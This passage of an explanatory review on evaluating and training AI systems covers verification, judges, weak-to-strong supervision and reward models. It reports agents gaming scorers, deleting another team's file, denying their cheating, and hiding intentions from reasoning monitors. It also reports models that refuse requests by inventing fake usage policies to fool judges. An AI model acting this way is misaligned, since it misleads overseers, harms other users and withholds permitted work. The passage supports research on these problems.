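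Reviewers of a software proof must trust the mathematical model of the machine and the proof checker, as well as the statement being proved (Keles, 2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). Keles argues that people should always name the properties a proof covers instead of calling a program "formally verified". Proving facts about compiled code, as Anthropic did, removes the need to trust the compiler, but reviewers still have to trust the description of the processor and the operating system. Keles doubts that anyone could write a complete definition of correctness for some software, such as a user interface.

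### Agents that cheat

Most tasks that companies give to AI agents have no formal statement, only a few tests or an instruction. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios with such tasks and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

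Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent told to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A check of the free space would have counted this as a success.

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the differences in cheating rates come from the models. A task with an imperfect check may be safe to give to one model and not to another. The rates don't measure how much quality is lost when an agent cheats. Loopholes may also remain even when the rate is low, and a later model could use them.

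How people describe the check also affects how often agents cheat, as does seeing a teammate cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". When many agents share their work during a search, a loophole found by one can therefore spread to the rest, and rejecting the first cheat may not stop this.

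Frontier models cheat too. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five of them on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when the testers asked.

### Solved problems and understanding

Even a correct proof of the intended theorem may not be what mathematicians most want. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving problems is a tool and a proxy for the real aim of understanding.

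*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news service 第一财经, explains why 25 Fields medallists issued a joint warning. In the past, the solution to a famous problem usually brought new methods or concepts, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The medallists fear that producing verdicts of "true" or "false" ever faster will destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They also say companies announced some solutions too hastily to identify what was new or to credit earlier work.

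This is an argument about fidelity. The number of solved problems may have been a good proxy for understanding while people solved them, because people generally had to understand a proof to find it. An AI search can produce a valid proof that nobody understands. The day after the Unique Games proof was released, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without help from AI.

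Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematical understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept results such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

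A proof that nobody understands on its first day may become clear later, so early reactions can't settle the dispute. Some evidence supports Nguyen. Human mathematicians substantially improved on OpenAI's result about distances within weeks, which they could hardly have done without understanding it. Moshkovitz also thought there was a lot to learn from the strange new construction in the Unique Games proof. But a result that people can improve in weeks is much easier to understand than 17.4 million lines of Lean.

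### Work that people or laboratories judge

AI has improved rapidly at freelance work even though the results are hard to check, which suggests that rapid progress does not require easy checking. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real paid projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. People judged whether a client would find each result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

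This is strong evidence against a strict reading of the law, since human judgment of a whole project is slow, expensive and partly subjective. A weaker form of the law might still hold. Models may have learned much of what they needed, such as programming and using software tools, on tasks that were easier to check. The judges also had a professional's finished work to compare against, which makes judging easier, much as an answer key does. The 41.3% result is still far below what models score on many automatically marked tests.

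Epoch AI's results seem to fit the law better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its staff on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

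GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Scores on easily marked tests therefore didn't reflect a large difference in the quality of the work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, a systematic error that would carry over into any training that used them as judges. But Epoch's study compares models with a fixed standard at one point in time, so it doesn't measure whether they are improving more slowly at this work than at mathematics.

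Protein design is a third kind of case, where the check is reliable but slow. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models had designed proteins that showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News (2026), which summarised a report in *Nature*.

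A success rate of 11% is useful when a reliable test can identify the successes. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 20 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. A laboratory can run 20 tests, even though each takes far longer than the few seconds that Wei's second condition allows. Slow checking is a much greater obstacle to training, which may need many thousands of results. Binding is also only a proxy for usefulness as a medicine, as the history of drug discovery shows.

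These cases suggest that checking matters more for how a model learns than for where it can apply what it has learned.

### Research that is hard to judge

The law has its most serious consequences for research that even experts can't easily judge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers one example, alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks AI will probably have to do much of this research if the research is to keep up with increasingly capable systems. People would then need some way to tell good research from bad.

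Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some projects try to improve a number, such as the accuracy of a detector. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, but other researchers can repeat the experiments and test the predictions. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge. For example, neither an experiment nor a formal proof can currently settle whether a safety argument will still hold for systems much more capable than today's. An AI that learned from experts' approval might become good at convincing experts, whether or not its arguments are right. An AI with aims of its own might also deliberately do poor work where nobody could tell.

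Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. AI could first speed up the experimental part of alignment research, where evaluation is easier, and the results could help people evaluate the conceptual part. Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that many other fields have similar problems with evaluation. Those problems should slow the automation of research that makes AI more capable, and they give companies a financial reason to look for solutions.

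One reply to the essay disputes this last point. Most economically valuable work, it argues, is eventually evaluated because failures become obvious. Code that only appears to work will soon cause problems, and a company with a bad head of marketing will notice that it has no new customers. In the reply's example, an owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises it a reward for turning the money into $1 billion. The owner spends a year looking for fraud and other misconduct before giving the reward. If the AI is motivated by the reward and can plan far enough ahead, it could make the money without anyone having learned to judge its individual decisions. Companies could then automate most of the economy and still have no method for evaluating alignment research.

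Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. Training on results that take months or years to arrive is slow, and there are few such results to learn from. The reply is that people reached the Moon without practising on other Moon landings, so a capable AI might also succeed at a long project without training on similar ones.

The rise in the Remote Labor Index gives this answer some support, because models became much better at whole projects that take a lot of effort to judge. But a freelance project takes hours or days, and most of its defects are visible when the client receives it. Epoch found that models struggle to identify important results, which suggests that this progress may not extend as easily to research judgment.

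Waiting for failures also works only if people can still correct them. The reply and Carlsmith agree that this is where alignment differs from most other work, since an AI that had taken control could prevent anyone from withholding its reward. They disagree about whether commercial pressure will produce the evaluation methods that alignment research needs. If many profitable tasks have failures that stay hidden for a long time, companies will have to learn to judge work before its results are known. Otherwise, companies can wait for failures to appear, and alignment researchers will have to develop those methods largely by themselves.

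## Can a system become better than its evaluator?

If a system can become better than the evaluator that trains it, people who can't reliably judge alignment research might still be able to train an AI to do it well. "Better" can mean two things. A system may produce work that its evaluator could never have produced, which is common and compatible with evaluation limiting optimisation. A system may also be right about cases that its evaluator gets wrong, which contradicts a strict version of the limit. Language models have done this in experiments, mainly when the evaluator's mistakes were random or the model had already learned a lot about the task.

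AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, became better than its evaluator, the rules of chess, only in the sense that it could find good moves, which the rules don't provide. It learned by playing against itself, given only those rules, and became far stronger than any human player. The rules determine without error who has won a game. AlphaZero's estimates of who was winning mid-game were poor at first, and the final results kept correcting them.

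### Judging and producing

Judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, but which anyone can quickly check is working. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike applies the same idea to bugs. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

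John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies that judging a solution is not easier in general than producing one. The belief that judging is easier often comes from computer science, where the class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think many of these problems are hard to solve. But NP leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check, so this doesn't mean checking is easier for every problem. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

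In practice, someone who commissions a program doesn't have to judge every possible program. If it isn't obvious that a program will stop, they can reject it and ask for a simpler one. They can also ask for evidence. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy and recognising the result as a product of two primes is very hard, but anyone who is also given the primes can check it at once.

These remedies fail when a program looks obviously harmless but isn't. A reviewer has to search the whole program for a flaw that its author needs to hide in only one place. A reported flaw is usually easy to confirm, but it is much harder to confirm that none remain. If the reviewer would miss the same flaw again, the error is systematic, and an optimiser can exploit it. So even where judging work is easier than producing it, that difference explains only how a system can outperform its evaluator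 at producing work, not how it can be right where the evaluator is wrong.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much language models gain from judging their own work. A model answers each question 128 times, scores the answers, and keeps those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the average quality of the answers it keeps minus the average quality of all its answers. If the model simply accepts or rejects each answer to a question, the gap is precision minus p, the share of its answers that are correct. In terms of the true positive rate t and false positive rate f, this equals

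gap = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The gap is positive if the model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and zero if its verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model size. A model that has not learned a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters) from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing. Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is easy to check in principle, but such tasks may still be too hard for a particular evaluator to check.

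Song and colleagues then trained each model on the answers it had accepted and repeated the process. On school maths problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in a large number of attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognise some rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones. Systematic errors would have this effect, because the models would accept the same wrong answers in every round.

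Combining checks helped a little. When the 72-billion-parameter model kept only answers that passed three kinds of check, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with at most 2.5 for any single check. Newer models are much better at answering and judging, so these figures may not hold for them.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Filtering keeps whatever the evaluator accepts, including its mistakes. A model that learns from the evaluator's labels can sometimes avoid learning the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on true labels, which gave its ceiling. Their measure was the performance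 gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from true labels. In one experiment on classifying images, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and a student trained on true labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 points of an 18.3-point gap, which gives a PGR of 0.42.

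Students beat their supervisors in almost every experiment. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model whose supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student.

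The large model probably made these gains because it had already learned much of what it needed from its original training text, and the labels only had to indicate which task to do. Since the model had information about true quality from a source other than the evaluator, the evaluator's errors didn't have to limit it.

The student did much worse when it was trained as a reward model for ChatGPT, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Training it first on the text of the conversations and stopping at the best moment raised this to 30–40%, but finding that moment required true labels. These results are the most relevant to optimisation because developers train language models against reward models. However, Burns and colleagues measured only the reward models' accuracy, so it is unclear how accurate the models would remain when language models are optimised against them.

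Burns and colleagues warn that their results on language tasks may be too optimistic. GPT-4's training text probably contained similar tasks with human answers, but there may be no such text for abilities that people lack. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student had never seen labelled images. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make it easier for them to copy human mistakes.

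### Random and learnable mistakes

Suppose a supervisor marks answers as right or wrong and is mistaken about 20% of them. If the mistakes are random, a student trained on these labels can average them out. Among 25 answers that the student treats alike, most of the labels will be wrong only about once in 2,700 cases, so a student that follows the majority will almost always be right.

Now suppose that 20% of the answers are long, and that the supervisor mislabels all of these but labels the rest correctly. The student could learn either the true rule or a copying rule, which gives the opposite label on long answers. The table shows how many of the supervisor's labels each rule matches.

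| Supervisor's mistakes | True rule matches | Copying rule matches | True accuracy of the better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 68% | 100% |
| All long answers | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Training favours the rule that matches more labels. The student therefore learns the true rule if the supervisor's mistakes are random, but learns to copy the mistakes if they depend on length. More labels make each outcome more certain. But a student that can't detect length, or that stops training before it learns the exception, will learn the true rule either way. Whether a systematic error limits the student therefore depends on what the student can learn as well as on the supervisor.

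Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on science questions. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and hardly improved on it. When the researchers flipped true labels at random, keeping the error rate the same, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that was easy to copy, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

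The mistakes of real small models were systematic but fairly hard to copy. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Students still copied some mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

### What the student inherits

Even a student that filters out many of its teacher's mistakes can't improve without limit. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed simple networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. A narrow teacher learns from true values, and a very wide student learns from the teacher's predictions. Oliveira and Paquette proved that the student's average squared error is at least the square of the teacher's, on a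 scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can therefore at best produce a student with an error of 0.01.

The square comes from splitting the teacher's error into two parts. Suppose the target is a single pattern and the teacher's error is x. The teacher captures only a share 1 − x of the pattern, and missing the rest adds x² to its error. The other x(1 − x) comes from spurious detail, which varies with the teacher's random features. The student can avoid learning this detail by stopping early, but it can't recover the missing share of the pattern from the teacher's predictions. If x is 0.1, the student can remove 0.09 of the error, and 0.01 remains. If the target combines several patterns, the average of x² is at least the square of the average of x, so the limit still holds.

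For some simple targets, a student that stops training at the right time gets within a constant factor of this limit. A student that trains too long ends up reproducing the teacher. More complicated targets may contain patterns that require different stopping times, which makes the improvement smaller. Oliveira and Paquette derived these results from approximate formulas for large networks, which closely matched their simulations.

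*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also finds a limit that depends on the weak model's errors. In its theory, the weak model's labels draw out features that the strong model learned earlier, and the strong model keeps its knowledge of other tasks.

A supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how good its student will be. In an example from *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. These figures arise if the student's own limitations add an error of 2 and the supervisors' error has two parts, of sizes 4 and 1. If the student can represent only one part, it inherits only that part, so its total error is 3 with the smaller part and 6 with the larger. In the second case, it does worse than its supervisors did on average.

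### Closing the gap with AI researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer, which is what a reward model does. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23). Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then found training methods that recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

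One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, combines the weak model's labels with the strong model's predictions. Before training, it collects the strong model's prediction for each pair of responses. It then estimates how the weak model's error rates vary with features such as its confidence, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each label is to be correct. The strong model's prediction counts for more where the weak model seems unreliable. The strong model trains on the revised labels, and its new predictions help to revise them again. This can correct the weak model's systematic errors, as long as the strong model doesn't share them.

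The experiment had an accurate evaluator as well as the weak supervisor. The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received the true PGR each time, which guided their choice of training method. They also exploited the scoring, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak labels.

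Performance on new tasks is a better test of the methods. The best method also worked on maths and coding, while another worked on maths but not on coding. Wen and colleagues then applied the Bayesian method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was only half a point, which could have been chance. They found that the strong model's initial predictions on this data were too weak to correct the labels, although a better way of obtaining those predictions might have helped.

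### Measuring a system and training it

A weak supervisor may be good enough to train a better system but not to show that the system is better. In the earlier example with long answers, a perfect student agrees with only 80% of the supervisor's labels, while a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes agrees with all of them, so the worse student scores higher when those labels are used as the test.

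Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not show whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. They construct two situations in which the supervisor and the student each make the same predictions but the correct answers differ, so only true labels can distinguish the two. The student's squared error is higher than the supervisor's in the first situation (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the second (8.25 against 11.25). The student ignores part of the supervisor's prediction, which raises its error if that part was correct and lowers it if that part was wrong.

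A small number of true labels can correct a large number of verdicts from an AI judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) analyses how many labels this saves when one language model judges another. The standard method averages the judge's verdicts over many answers, then adds the average difference between the true labels and the judge's verdicts on a labelled sample. This removes the judge's bias, but the correction is uncertain when the sample is small.

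If the judge's verdicts are free and the method weights them optimally, the number of true labels needed falls to a share

1 − ρ²

of the original number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers. A judge of this kind can therefore save at most half of the true labels.

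To see why, suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and that the judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge catches c of the wrong answers, it misses 100 − c, so it must also mark c correct answers as wrong. Only half of the answers it rejects are therefore wrong. Even if it catches all 100 wrong answers, ρ² is only 0.44, and the evaluation still needs 56% of the true labels. If it catches 50, the evaluation needs 80%. When the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, the highest possible ρ² approaches one half as those mistakes become rarer.

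The savings were usually smaller in practice. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts saved less than half of the labels, except when a strong judge evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead saved more, but still less than half when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

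The limit doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering, because the judge can be more accurate than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, using it can save up to three-quarters of the labels under the bound. A large generation-verification gap therefore also reduces the number of labels needed for measurement.

Training depends less on the judge than measurement does. A student model can combine the judge's imperfect labels with what it already knows, and it may not learn some of the judge's mistakes. A measurement based on the judge's verdicts includes all of the judge's systematic errors unless true labels reveal them. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can differ greatly between models, so a correction for an old model may be wrong for a new one.

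The bias can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. A model that correctly answers every question the judge gets right, and half of those the judge gets wrong, has a true accuracy of 90%. It also scores 90%, because it shares half of the judge's mistakes. A perfect model scores only 80%. Among models that are right wherever the judge is right, higher accuracy means a lower score.

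Another way to save labels is to use prior knowledge about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. If both rates are known exactly, the model's accuracy is

p = (share of answers accepted − f) / (t − f),

which requires no new labels. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a judge that accepts 73% of a model's answers implies an accuracy of 80%. But stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to detect. If f is really 0.3 for the new model, its accuracy is only about 72%, and the judge's verdicts alone would not reveal the difference.

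## Can the evaluator be improved as the search goes on?

An evaluator that was accurate for an old model may be wrong about a new one. Engineers handle this by periodically running an accurate simulation, but most language tasks have no such simulation. Developers can instead collect new labels, combine several evaluators, divide a judgement into smaller ones, give the evaluator help, or replace it. Each method removes some errors, but errors shared by all the available sources of judgement are likely to remain.

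### Fresh labels on current outputs

A reward model usually learns from answers written by the starting model. It can fit those answers as well as possible and still be wrong about what the model writes later. Suppose an answer's true quality is 4x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words, and the reward model can only represent quality as a straight line. If the starting model's lengths are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2, so longer answers always score higher. As training lengthens the answers, the score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at x = 2, returns to its starting level at x = 3 and reaches zero at x = 4.

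More labels on the original answers would not correct this systematic error, because the line already fits those answers as well as a straight line can. Labels on answers around x = 3 would give a slope of −2 and make the model write shorter answers again. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this explanation of overoptimisation.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found signs of this problem in real reward models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds and were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. As they trained a language model against one of these reward models, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank its outputs.

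The usual remedy is to repeat the whole process. People judge the updated model's outputs, and developers retrain the reward model on these judgements before training the language model again (*RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated rounds in AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark, starting with ordinary training against a fixed reward model. Overoptimisation tended to decrease in later rounds, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences.

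The gains also shrank from round to round, and Wang and colleagues note that the gains depended on how the researchers carried data forward. Some ways of choosing the starting model for each round often failed to undo early overoptimisation. If a later reward model keeps the old labels, it also has more data, which may explain part of the improvement. A cleaner test would compare new labels on current outputs with the same number of extra labels on the original outputs.

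Fresh labels are expensive, and they can repeat systematic errors in people's judgement, such as the preference for flattery that affected GPT-4o.

### Averaging reward models

A reward model's errors are systematic, but other reward models may not share the errors that came from chance events in training. Averaging the models' scores reduces the errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising a language model against a growing ensemble of reward models leads towards the best model for their average reward. This is also the best model for the true reward if the reward models' errors average to zero, but any bias they share remains.

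Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models on a summarisation task. They selected summaries using best-of-N, and a larger reward model compared these with the starting model's summaries. Summaries selected with a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Using five reward models built on the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and using five that were pretrained separately raised it to 90%.

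The ensembles did not remove errors that their members shared. In a chat task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were lists. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. A model rewarded for factual accuracy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are very different from their training data.

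### Weighting verifiers without an answer key

A simple average gives a poor evaluator as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that estimates how reliable each verifier is, mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Weaver converts their scores into votes to accept or reject an answer, and discards low-quality verifiers.

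Weaver assumes that the verifiers' votes are independent of one another among correct answers, and also among wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, and let tᵢ and fᵢ be verifier i's true and false positive rates. Verifiers i and j then both accept an answer with probability

p·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − p)·fᵢ·fⱼ.

If their votes were unrelated, this would equal the product of their separate acceptance rates. The difference between the two is

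cᵢⱼ = p(1 − p)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ).

Every cᵢⱼ can be calculated from the votes without labels. With three verifiers, c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ equals p(1 − p)(t₁ − f₁)², which shows how well the first verifier separates correct answers from wrong ones.

For example, suppose half of all answers are correct and verifiers A, B and C each accept half of them. If c is 0.08 for A and B, 0.04 for A and C, and 0.02 for B and C, the formula gives 0.16 for A. Dividing by p(1 − p), which is 0.25, gives 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so t − f is 0.8, assuming A does better than chance. Since A accepts half of all answers, t must be 0.9 and f 0.1. The same method gives the rates for B and C.

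| Verifier | t | f | Effect of acceptance on the odds | Effect of rejection on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | × 9 | × 0.11 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | × 2.33 | × 0.43 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |

If A accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that it is correct are 9 × 0.43 × 0.67, or about 2.6 to 1. The answer is therefore 72% likely to be correct, although a majority vote would reject it. With more verifiers there are more equations than unknowns, and Weaver finds the rates that best fit the equations. It needs labels only to estimate a few overall statistics, such as p, and uses labels for 1% of the questions to do so.

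Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks, and used up to 33 reward models and language-model judges to choose among the answers. The table shows average accuracy across the four benchmarks and accuracy on GPQA, the benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

| Method of choosing an answer | Average | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
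| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Errors that verifiers share can make this method's estimates wrong, because it uses agreement as a sign of accuracy. If B and C made many of the same mistakes, c for that pair might be 0.08 instead of 0.02. The formula would then give t − f as 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, the reverse of their true values. In the experiments, adding verifiers helped less and less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

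Weaver needs so few labels that developers could re-estimate the weights each time the generator changes. But in the experiments, Weaver only chose among finished answers from a fixed model. A model trained against Weaver's combined score might learn to produce answers that most of the verifiers overrate.

### Checking one step at a time

Judging each step of a long proof or program is often easier than judging the whole, and it can steer the search away from bad answers early. But small errors in a step checker can add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a checker that estimates how well an unfinished answer is likely to turn out. The generator chooses each token with a probability proportional to the language model's probability for it times the checker's estimate.

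In one example, the generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. An ideal generator would use a and b equally often. Suppose the checker overrates every unfinished string ending in a by 10%. The generator then chooses a 52.4% of the time. In a string of 100 letters, two extra a's are hard to notice. A string of 10,000 letters has about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, although chance would normally change the number by only about 50. Almost every string of that length is unlike what the ideal generator would write.

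In another example, the checker's estimates are one step late. They don't help the generator choose the next token, because every option gets the same estimate. They can still show that the previous token was a mistake, but this is useful only if the generator can go back.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the generator delete its last token. The chance of deletion is proportional to the checker's estimate for the current unfinished answer, and the chance of adding each token follows the same rule as before. If the checker overrates an unfinished answer, the generator reaches it more often but also backs out of it more often, and the two effects balance.

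This method can provably come as close as desired to the ideal distribution of finished answers if the scores for finished answers are exact and the estimates for unfinished ones are never wrong by more than a fixed factor. Under these conditions, even systematic errors in the step checker slow the search without lowering the quality of its answers. The number of moves grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with its square in an improved version. If the final scores are also inexact, backtracking still stops errors from compounding but can't guarantee the ideal distribution.

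In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, with and without backtracking. Both methods produced only valid test cases, but backtracking gave a better spread of lengths, with an average error of 69.8 (standard error 8.0) compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6) without it. This is moderate evidence of an improvement. The types of test case were about equally well distributed under both methods. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits mostly require extra computation.

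Step checkers can also have biases that training exploits. According to Wang and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that checkers gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

Rubrics divide a judgement by criterion instead of by step. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained language models against the small judges. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, training led to overoptimisation. Giving these judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b still didn't produce models that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. A judge with a rubric may still be unable to tell whether an answer meets the criteria.

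### Critique and debate

A critique can help a judge without adding any information. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* explains why. Suppose that whether an answer is correct depends only on the problem and the answer, and that a critic sees nothing else. Anything in the critique that bears on correctness then follows from what the judge already has. In the notation of information theory,

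I(correctness; critique | problem, answer) = 0.

A judge with unlimited computing power could work out every useful objection without help, but a real judge can't. Given a comment that line 212 of a 500-line proof divides by n − 3, which is zero when n = 3, a real judge can quickly check that line instead of searching the whole proof.

The argument assumes the judge already knows what makes an answer correct. A critic who knows other relevant facts, such as whether a cited experiment took place, could inform even an unlimited judge.

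Critique is most useful against errors, including systematic ones, that a judge would recognise once they were pointed out. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Ideally, the judge only has to settle the point the models disagree on. Debate fails if the judge cannot tell a good objection from a bad one, or if a false claim is easier to make than to refute.

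An explanation can also mislead a judge when it comes only from the model being judged. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b gave very high ratings to models trained with small judges that reasoned before scoring. The models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. This worked even though gpt-oss-120b's instructions included a rule meant to prevent such tricks.

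The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1. On a creative-writing test, a model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A critic could have pointed out that the policy did not exist, but the experiment didn't include one. It therefore shows that one-sided explanations are dangerous, but it doesn't show that debate fails.

Training can also make a model's explanations less informative. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues on coding agents that cheated. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only their actions. When the researchers used the monitor in training, some agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

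### Replacing the evaluator on a schedule

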